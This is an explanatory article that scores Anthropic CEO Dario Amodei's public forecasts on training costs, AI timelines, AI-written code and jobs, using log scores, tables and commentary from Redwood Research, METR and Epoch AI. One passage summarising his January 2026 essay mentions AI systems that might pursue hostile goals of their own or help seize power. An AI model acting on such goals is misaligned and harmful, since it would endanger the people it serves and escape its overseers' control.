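# Dario Amodei's forecasting record as Anthropic CEO: code, jobs, timelines and risk

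## How does Dario Amodei forecast AI, and how can his forecasts be scored?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He trained in physics and computational neuroscience, then worked at Baidu, at Google and for about five years at OpenAI, where he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and some colleagues there were among the first to document scaling laws, the pattern that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and data. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff (Fortune, 2023). Since 2023 he has made many dated public predictions about how fast AI will improve, what it will cost, whose work it will take over and what harm it could do.

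Amodei has an interest in people believing his forecasts. Anthropic needs enormous sums to train its models, and a forecast that the best models will soon cost $10 billion each is also a reason to invest in Anthropic. He wants laws too, and his case for export controls (US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China) relies on the premise that decisive AI systems are close. But he also has a financial reason not to overestimate growth. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic must order computing power long before it knows its revenue. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told an interviewer that if he bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. So he orders less than his own growth curve would suggest. These incentives don't make any given forecast wrong, but they are a good reason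 to check the forecasts against his original words.

### The scaling argument

Nearly all of Amodei's forecasts follow from one argument. AI systems get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when they are trained with more computation and data, and companies are multiplying the computation every year. So abilities that seem distant are probably a few years away.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, put numbers on this for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The power of an AI system, he wrote, is roughly the product of three things: how many chips a company trains it on, how fast those chips are, and how effective the training algorithms are. The number of chips was growing 2–5x a year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, which is 1.4–2x a year. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling yearly. Multiplied out:

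- slow case: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7x a year
- fast case: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20x a year

Over three years, the slow case compounds to about 180x and the fast case to 8,000x, so someone who accepted all his inputs could still be off by a factor of 40 in predicting where things would stand in 2026.

The hardware part of his forecast has held up. Excluding algorithmic improvements, his figures imply that training computation grows 2.8x to 10x a year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, measures growth of about 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020.

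In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei used invented numbers to illustrate how computation turns into ability. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. A developer whose inputs grow 5.7–20x a year takes between 0.75 and 1.3 of those tenfold steps annually, which adds 15 to 26 percentage points on his invented scale. Amodei talks so often about "the exponential" because multiplying inputs at a steady rate gives steady progress.

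The argument has weaknesses, and Amodei has acknowledged a couple of them. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in April 2024 that he expected the trends to continue "by induction," because "they appear to have been correct for the last few years." *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve* (2024), a blog post with extracts from that interview, is skeptical and predicts that scaling will top out within a decade or two. Amodei has also said, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that average performance is predictable, like climate statistics, while the arrival of a particular skill is more like the weather on one day. This matters for scoring him because many of his best-known forecasts are about particular skills, or about what employers will do with them, and the scaling laws don't provide dates for either.

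Amodei says the curve leads to "powerful AI," a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence" and defined in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do any remote work for days or weeks unaided, and can run as millions of copies. He calls all those copies working at once a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." At a March 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described it as a country of genius remote workers who still face the limits of the physical world. A model that wins mathematics prizes but needs a person to check on it every hour doesn't meet his definition of powerful AI.

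### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A scorable forecast has an event, a scope, a date and a probability, and sometimes a condition. Amodei nearly always gives the event and usually gives a date, but he often leaves out the scope and the probability.

Whether one of Amodei's statements can be scored often depends on a word like "may." At the Council on Foreign Relations he said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." That is a forecast, although he didn't say whose code. In the next sentence he said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. If that hadn't happened, he could fairly have replied that he only said "may." A scorer who credits such statements when they come true and excuses them when they don't will make any forecaster look good. The fair rule is to give them neither credit nor blame,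 but still report what happened.

A conditional forecast can be scored only when its condition holds. Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about AI and biological weapons applied to a world without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations," so the absence of an attack in a world with some guardrails doesn't refute it.

Where he does give a probability, the log score can grade it. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, then

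- score = ln(p) if the event happens
- score = ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

On the logarithmic score, a perfect forecast gets zero and all others get negative scores. In March 2025 Amodei put his confidence that the trend would continue to powerful AI, within two to "maybe four" years, at "70 or 80 percent." Using the midpoint, 75%, he scores ln(0.75) = −0.29 if it arrives in time and ln(0.25) = −1.39 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 50% would score −0.69 either way. Amodei therefore scores 0.41 more than that forecaster if he is right and 0.69 less if he is wrong. Over many such forecasts, he would need to be right more than about 63% of the time to come out ahead.

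Under this rule, if the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q·ln(p) + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p). This is highest when p = q, so a forecaster can't do better on average by exaggerating. A forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen scores ln(0), which is minus infinity. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that several US companies "will definitely have" millions of chips in 2026–2027, but people don't use "definitely" to mean exactly 100%, so it would be unfair to score his forecast that way. It would also be unfair to turn his "good chance" into 70% and then grade him on a number he never gave.

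One probability is too little to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Most of his forecasts can therefore get only a verdict in words:

- *Came true*: the event happened, at the scope he gave, by his date.
- *Came true late*: it happened after his date.
- *Failed*: the date has passed and it hasn't happened.
- *Still open*: the date hasn't passed.
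- *Cannot be scored*: he gave no date or no usable test, he said only "may" or "could," or the condition never held.

### A worked case: what it costs to train a model

Scoring Amodei's forecasts of training cost depends on what exactly they cover, even though they look like the easiest to check because they are in dollars.

The earliest forecast is from an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, evidently in 2023. Amodei said the most expensive models then cost about $100 million. He predicted models "on the order of $1B" from several companies the next year, and models costing "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025.

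In the Klein interview, which the New York Times published on April 12, 2024, Amodei said that models then in training, due out later that year or early the next, were "closer in cost to $1 billion." He predicted that "in 2025 and 2026, we'll get more towards $5 or $10 billion." Klein also mentioned a figure of $100 billion, but Amodei agreed only that training was getting more and more expensive.

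In June 2024, Amodei spoke of models going "to 10 or a hundred billion" dollars on the podcast of Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). He added, "I think that will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027." Asked whether a $10 billion model would come the next year, he said that training "could start sometime in 2025." ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* left out these dates and opened by saying that costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade," a much safer prediction than the one he made.

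The date for a run approaching $10 billion had slipped from 2025, to 2025 and 2026, to "maybe 2027," in well under a year. Because the last version joins the two amounts with "or," a single $10 billion run by the end of 2027 would make it true, so the $100 billion half can't be scored by itself.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by adding up the wear on the hardware during the run and the energy it uses. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg charts Epoch's database and finds that, as of July 2026, the most expensive known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, about ten times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A more direct figure for the first batch of forecasts is Epoch's estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all its released models combined, including GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

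The $1 billion model that was supposedly already in training does not appear in public estimates, though the miss isn't large. Amodei told Klein that he was thinking of chips rented by the hour, and rental prices include the cloud company's profit, which Epoch's method leaves out. That could plausibly explain a twofold gap, but not the gap to $5 billion, let alone $10 billion. His 2023 forecast of several billion dollars in 2025 failed. The forecast he gave Klein runs until December 31, 2026, and no known model is close to meeting it.

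The serious objection is that Epoch's cost estimates cover only some models, and a company could have spent far more on a run without publishing enough for anyone to estimate it. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, about a tenth of its research computing went to final runs. If that share still holds, and if the entire $50 billion is for research, which is a very generous assumption, all of OpenAI's final runs this year will total $5 billion. A single $5 billion run would require putting all of that into one model, or a much larger share of computing going to final runs. Either is possible, but it would be surprising.

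The verdicts depend on the scope used. OpenAI's $50 billion is roughly triple its 2025 computing budget, which implies it spent about $17 billion that year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of about $35 billion.

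| Forecast | One training run | One company's yearly computing bill | One data center's capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 billion, by early 2025 | Failed, narrowly | Came true | Came true |
| $5–10 billion, in 2025 and 2026 | Still open until December 31, 2026; no known run is close | Came true | Came true |
| $10 billion or $100 billion, by "maybe 2027" | Still open until the end of 2027 | Came true at $10 billion; still open at $100 billion | Came true at $10 billion; still open at $100 billion |

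The columns differ mostly because a training run uses a site for only part of its hardware's life. If the New Carlisle hardware lasts five years and a developer gives the whole site to one model for three months, the run uses a twentieth of the $35 billion, or $1.75 billion. Quoting the price of the site as the price of the model would overstate it twentyfold.

Amodei's cost forecasts should be scored against the column for single training runs, and on that measure they have done badly. He talked about what "a model would cost," and he explained that cost to Klein as chips multiplied by the time they run. In his January 2025 essay, he insisted on separating the cost of one model from a company's total spending, and disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Since he draws this distinction himself, a company's total spending shouldn't be used to defend his forecasts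 of what one model would cost.

His own Senate figures should have made him more careful. If the number of chips grows 2–5x a year and chip prices stay flat, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost between $800 million and $12.5 billion in 2026. His public forecasts were near the top of that range, but the known record is near the bottom. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, made a better projection. It cited Amodei's figure for that year but extrapolated the measured trend, which put the largest runs above $1 billion only by 2027.

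### The falling price of a given ability

Amodei's second claim about cost is that matching last year's best model gets cheaper, even though the best model gets more expensive every year. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence was falling "roughly by about 4X a year." He had first guessed at that number in the January essay, where he started from a 2020 estimate by his team of 1.68x a year from better algorithms alone, said that progress had probably sped up since, and arrived at "maybe ~4x/year."

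Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

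Amodei's 4x a year was mainly about the falling cost of training a model to a given level, while the 13x is about the cost of running one, so the gap between them does not by itself show that he was too cautious. He did say that the two costs move together. His example was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks 15 months later at about a tenth of the price. That works out at 6.3x a year, already faster than his 4x. The 13x is also an average of rates that change over time. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls at 75x a year at first and at 4.7x a year two years later. Other measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5x on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2x on another. The 4x was too low as a guide to what users would pay, but it cannot be scored as a forecast because Amodei was describing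 a current rate and gave no end date.

In the same answer he said that spending on smarter models was rising "something like 10X a year," which more than offset the savings. His training-cost forecasts use the same rate, rising from $100 million to $1 billion to $10 billion in yearly steps. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. The cost of the most expensive known training run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4.

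## Is "powerful AI" arriving when he said it would?

Amodei expects this spending to produce powerful AI, and he has been predicting when it will arrive since 2024. It had not arrived as of early December 2026, but his forecast is not yet overdue, because the earliest firm date that he or Anthropic gave extends into 2027.

### The dates he gave

Amodei's August 2023 forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast set an easier test. He thought that in two to three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviewed him again in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) and told him that he had been right. But Patel found this unsatisfying, because he had assumed that a system that could talk like that would also automate large parts of white-collar work.

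The later forecasts are about powerful AI itself. Amodei made them in three essays, *Machines of Loving Grace*, *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and in two interviews. Anthropic made its own in March 2025, in a submission to the White House and a blog post about it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a critique from autumn 2025, quotes both.

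| Date | Where | Wording | Stated confidence | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast | A model that passes for a well-educated human for an hour, in two to three years | No figure | August 2026 (came true) |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026," but "could take much longer" | No figure | Never |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's White House submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "will be built during this Administration" | No figure | January 2029 |
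| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post | "late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" | Mid-2027 |
| March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | "another two years, three years, maybe four years" | "70 or 80 percent" | March 2029 |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | "a decent chance" | January 2028 |
| February 2026 | Patel's interview | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years | "50/50" | February 2029 |
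| February 2026 | Patel's interview | Within ten years | 90% in one answer, 95–99% in another | February 2036 |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | If scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer" | "likely" | June 2028 |

Between October 2024 and March 2025, the earliest date in Amodei's range for powerful AI slipped fourteen months, from January 2026 to March 2027. By June 2026 it had slipped only three more months, to June 2027, and the latest date in his range had moved earlier. If the earliest date had slipped by a month every month since March 2025, it would have been June 2028.

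Amodei's confidence seems to have fallen, while his date has barely changed. At the Council on Foreign Relations he gave a 70–80% chance of powerful AI by March 2029. Eleven months later he had a "50/50" hunch that it would arrive by February 2029, practically the same deadline. It would be unfair to make too much of this drop, since he also told Patel that he had "very high conviction" it would come within a few years, and people rarely keep their offhand probabilities consistent.

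Anthropic and Amodei have both described the 2024 essay's prediction as firmer than it was. Anthropic's blog post attributed "late 2026 or early 2027" to the essay, but Redwood Research pointed out that it makes only the weaker statement in the table. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he had written "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027," though he called it a hunch that could be off by a year or two. The firmer version is worse for his record because it would be close to failing, whereas the original "could come as early as 2026" cannot be scored.

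### The January 2026 essay

*The Adolescence of Technology* is mainly about risk. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. He then goes through what a national security adviser should fear: the newcomers might have hostile goals of their own, terrorists might use them, a dictator or a company might use them to seize power, they might wreck the labor market, or they might destabilize the world by changing it too fast.

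In the essay, Amodei reprints his 2024 definition of powerful AI and repeats that it may be one to two years away, without mentioning that he first said something similar fifteen months earlier. He acknowledges that it could be "considerably further out" and that the continuation of the exponential "is not certain." He is more confident that, if the exponential does continue, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. Fortune (2026) omitted the hedges and reported that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, perhaps his most explicit prediction yet.

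The essay's new argument is that AI is helping to build better AI. Amodei wrote that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, which was "already substantially accelerating" work on the next models, and that the company might be one to two years from a model that builds its successor by itself. A few weeks later he gave Patel a more modest estimate, that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months before.

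In a footnote, Amodei separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects on society, which may take a few years longer. This lets him reconcile his forecast that the technology will arrive in one to two years with his forecast that entry-level office jobs will be disrupted in one to five. The distinction is reasonable, since companies reorganize more slowly than models improve, but it makes his timeline for powerful AI harder to refute, because a normal-looking economy wouldn't prove that the technology hasn't arrived.

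### How much of the definition do current models meet?

Powerful AI should be able to prove unsolved theorems, and current models do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months.

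The definition also covers biology, engineering and writing, where the evidence is thinner. Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt, even over ten years, was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so he would have expected the proofs to come first, and they are weak evidence about the fields he was unsure of.

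Powerful AI must also be able to work alone for hours, days or weeks. In January Amodei cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks. It also found that the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time) was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate models would reach a 40-hour week in late January 2027 and two weeks in May. But they would still fail half the tasks of those lengths, which is too unreliable for genius-level work.

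Running millions of copies is probably the easiest requirement, since more than a billion people already use AI. Copies can also cooperate, at least with supervision. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Other requirements are harder to judge. The definition requires more skill with a computer than the best humans have. In February, Amodei told Patel that models were not yet reliable enough at using computers, although he recalled that their scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. Patel complained that models don't learn on the job. He said a human video editor becomes much more useful after six months of picking up his tastes, while a model stays about as good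 as on its first day. Amodei saw a good chance of solving this within a year or two, but thought powerful AI might not need to learn on the job, because a model can read an enormous amount of background before it starts.

The clearest shortfall is in Anthropic's own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated from its models' ratings that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that 26%, whereas the "country of geniuses" Amodei described could do all of the work.

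In February, Amodei gave Patel a simpler test. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, "Everyone in this room would know it," and so would everyone in Washington. By that test it still doesn't exist, and Amodei (2026) wrote as if it didn't in September, when he hoped in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to gain an extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability." His test will be less useful if powerful AI arrives one field at a time, since there may be no particular day when everyone recognizes that it has arrived. His latest essay suggests it might happen that way. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain."

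### Faster progress, and a deliberate brake

In February Amodei thought progress had been roughly what he expected, give or take a year or two. But by September he was writing that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. He also said he hadn't appreciated how fast it would progress, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

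Amodei now wants to slow AI development, which makes his forecast harder to score because he can deliberately delay the outcome he predicted. The delays so far are short. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving future models, and it is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Even six weeks is well under half the time METR's time horizon takes to double. Amodei could reasonably blame these measures for missing his date by two months, but not by two years.

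### Redwood Research's 6%

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Its critique also supplies the resolution criteria that Amodei never gave. Powerful AI, on its reading, could do virtually all of the following without human help:

- AI research and development, at least as fast as humans now advance it
- the remote part of scientific research at almost any given company or lab, in most relevant fields
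- the great majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The first is the most useful test, because employees of AI companies, at least, should be able to tell whether AI has taken over their research.

Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, while admitting that the wording was ambiguous. Amodei's February 2026 answers suggest less. A 50% chance within three years and 90% within ten are what a constant chance of about 21% a year would produce:

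- three years: 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%
- ten years: 1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 91%

The same rate gives about 24% by the end of April 2027. If his "50/50" covered two years instead of three, the figure would be about 33%. He never stated either number, but they suggest that his real disagreement with Redwood Research was over whether the probability was 6% or roughly a quarter to a third.

The critique also sets out what AI would have to do during 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. It would have to complete most day-long engineering tasks inside an AI company by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June, and most tasks lasting many months by September, then fully automate research engineering in December. Redwood Research suggests checking progress by halving METR's time horizon, because real work is messier than a benchmark. Halving 27 hours gives 13.5 hours, less than two working days. So in late November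 public models were just past the March milestone, about eight months behind schedule. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its current rate, they would reach the two-week milestone around August 2027, after the March 2027 deadline.

Redwood Research was also wrong, though by much less, because it expected slower progress. It predicted that December 2026 would look roughly like the March milestone, and it read METR's earlier trend as pointing to 16 hours by the end of the year. It had also written that if progress landed between the two views, it would shorten its own timelines and Anthropic should lengthen its. The comparison is imperfect because the halving is a guess, METR has changed its tasks, and the companies have stronger models that they haven't released. A further jump in speed could still prove the early-2027 forecast right, since its window stays open until July, but that now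 looks unlikely.

Most people erred in the opposite direction from Amodei, underestimating AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with proven records at predicting events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. A reader in early 2025 who added a year or two to Amodei's dates would probably have done better than one who trusted the consensus.

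### Did Anthropic buy like a believer?

Patel pressed Amodei on whether he acted on his own forecast. He argued that anyone who really expected a country of geniuses within one to three years should want the biggest data center possible. Human wages total around $50 trillion a year. If existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own or do AI research. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run an actual country of geniuses.

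Amodei answered that he was less sure about revenue than about the technology. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might start coming in one year after powerful AI arrives, or two, or at a stretch five. Being wrong by even one year could cause the bankruptcy he fears. He also doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would bring much more benefit than spending $300 billion.

This answer is reasonable, because someone who is 75% confident in a date still shouldn't make a bet that ruins the company if the date is wrong. But Patel pointed out that someone who thought the trillions were ten years away would act about as cautiously. Amodei rejected that comparison and said it was hard for him to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, a forecast that can be checked on December 31, 2029.

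Anthropic has since become less cautious. In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They are still less than a fifth of the $5 trillion that Amodei had told Patel he couldn't risk. It is now difficult to argue from Anthropic's spending that the company doubts Amodei's forecasts.

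### A century of biology in a decade

The most hopeful forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* is that AI will compress 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* notes that this period begins only once powerful AI exists, and Amodei confirmed this to Patel by calling its arrival the "starting gun." If powerful AI arrives between February 2027 and February 2029, the forecast falls due between 2032 and 2039. Even then it will be hard to score, because nobody knows what biologists would have achieved in a century without AI.

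Amodei predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a thousandfold one because the physical world is slow. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him saying that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust." Someone has to discover a cure, manufacture it, get it approved and deliver it. Amodei told Patel that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

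In June 2026 Amodei estimated that a drug typically takes 7–8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. At that speed, a drug that powerful AI designed on its first day would miss the five-year deadline, and meeting the ten-year deadline would leave only two or three years for discovery. So his forecast also depends on faster approval. He expects drugs with larger effects to need smaller trials, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal and human tests.

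The early evidence from 2026 is more about medical care than discovery. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI describes an October study in which its diagnostic system solved 83% of very difficult simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Diagnosing known diseases faster could help many patients, but it is different from curing them.

Amodei may also have changed the start date of his forecast about curing diseases. In September 2026, he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years," with no mention of waiting for powerful AI first. Counted from that essay, the ten years end in September 2036, even if powerful AI arrives late.

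## Did AI take over coding and office jobs on his schedule?

Amodei's forecasts about work have much earlier deadlines than his forecasts about medicine. His best-known forecast, that AI would soon write 90% of code, had a deadline of September 2025. It was wrong for the software industry as a whole, though it came true at Anthropic about a year late. His forecast about office jobs runs until May 2030, and unemployment has not yet moved toward the level he warned of.

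### Ninety percent of whose code?

On March 10, 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In the same answer, according to CFR's transcript, he said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He said this would make programmers more productive at first and that AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but he gave no date for that.

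Amodei spoke of "a world" in which AI writes the code, so he seems to have meant everybody's code, and on that reading the forecast failed. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft and Salesforce had each put AI's share of their code at about 30%. It also cited a study in the journal Science, which found that AI had written about 29% of US-made Python functions on GitHub, the main site where programmers store code. Those figures were already somewhat old. A better reason to think the industry missed the deadline is that Anthropic seems to have missed it too, despite its strong incentive to use its own product.

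In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase, and around 90% on a minority of teams. He drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if single-use scripts were also counted.

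Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of merged code above 80% in May. A footnote explained that the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code when they said "90% or more." The first official figure above 90% without that qualification appears to be in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, which covers code contributions in September. LeMagIT based the headline of *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) on that filing.

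| Period | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it counts | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Company-wide code, not further defined | A spokesperson, in Fortune |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions | Anthropic's filing |

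The figures in the table's first row make the forecast look better than the verdict there does. Shortly before Amodei spoke, Claude was writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. He predicted 90% within six months and it took about eighteen, but someone who expected the share to stay in single digits would have been much further off. Greenblatt expected it to take 9–15 months, or until June 2026 at the latest, so he may also have been slightly too optimistic.

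GitHub data crudely suggest that AI's share of coding across the industry has since risen a great deal. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved batches of changes) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. If people were still making a billion a year by hand, AI would account for roughly 93% of commits. But commits vary in size, and many of the new ones may come from hobby projects that nobody will ever use, so this can't show that AI now writes 90% of professional code.

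Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. A forecast of three to six months suggests a best guess of about four and a half, which he read as 65% confidence in success within six months. Suppose a skeptic had given it 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Amodei then gave failure a 35% chance and the skeptic gave it 80%, so on a log score in base 2 Amodei loses by

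log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

Someone who had trusted Amodei and the skeptic equally should now favor the skeptic by about 2.3 to 1. If the forecast had come true on time, Amodei would have won by log₂(0.65 / 0.20), or about 1.7 bits. Greenblatt thought he had won "a little over 1 bit." Amodei's loss is modest, and the calculation assumes he gave his forecast a 65% chance, a figure he never stated.

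### What he said after the deadline

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Either of the lower two figures would mean that his forecast had failed even at his own company. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams," and said that this wasn't uniform. Greenblatt, who quotes both statements, doesn't blame journalists for repeating the first one.

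That same month Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, was more careful. He said in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) that Claude Code wrote most of the code, but he declined to give a percentage because "we're still working on the science" of measuring it. It is hard to see how Amodei could have known that 90% was absolutely true when the head of the product had no number he was willing to publish.

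In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places," including Anthropic. That was closer to the truth, because AI may well have been writing 90% of Anthropic's code by then, on a broad count. But the transcript of the original March 2025 forecast doesn't support this narrower scope, because he named no company. A forecast that AI would write 90% of code at some companies would have received much less attention.

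Amodei also told Patel that people had mistaken his claim about lines of code for a claim that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers, and that "those things are worlds apart." On this point the transcript supports him, since he had said that programmers would still specify and design. But this doesn't answer Greenblatt, who was counting lines of code, not engineers.

### From lines of code to engineers' work

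To separate these claims, Amodei gave Patel a ladder that runs from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. Models write 100% of the lines.
3. Models do 90% of engineering tasks from end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. Models do 100% of today's engineering tasks, though engineers may find new work at a higher level.
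5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expects the fifth step to happen but didn't say when. Anthropic as a whole has now reached the first. Some of its engineers have reached the second, including Cherny, who told Fortune in January that AI wrote all of his code. The company as a whole had not reached it by March 2026, the date by which Amodei had said AI "may" be writing essentially all code. Because he only said "may," that forecast can't be scored.

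Amodei calls the first step "a very weak criterion," and Anthropic's data support this. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet when Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company suspects that even this is too high. In an early METR test described by Michigan Public, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, contrary to their expectations. That result no longer reflects what the tools can do, but it is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

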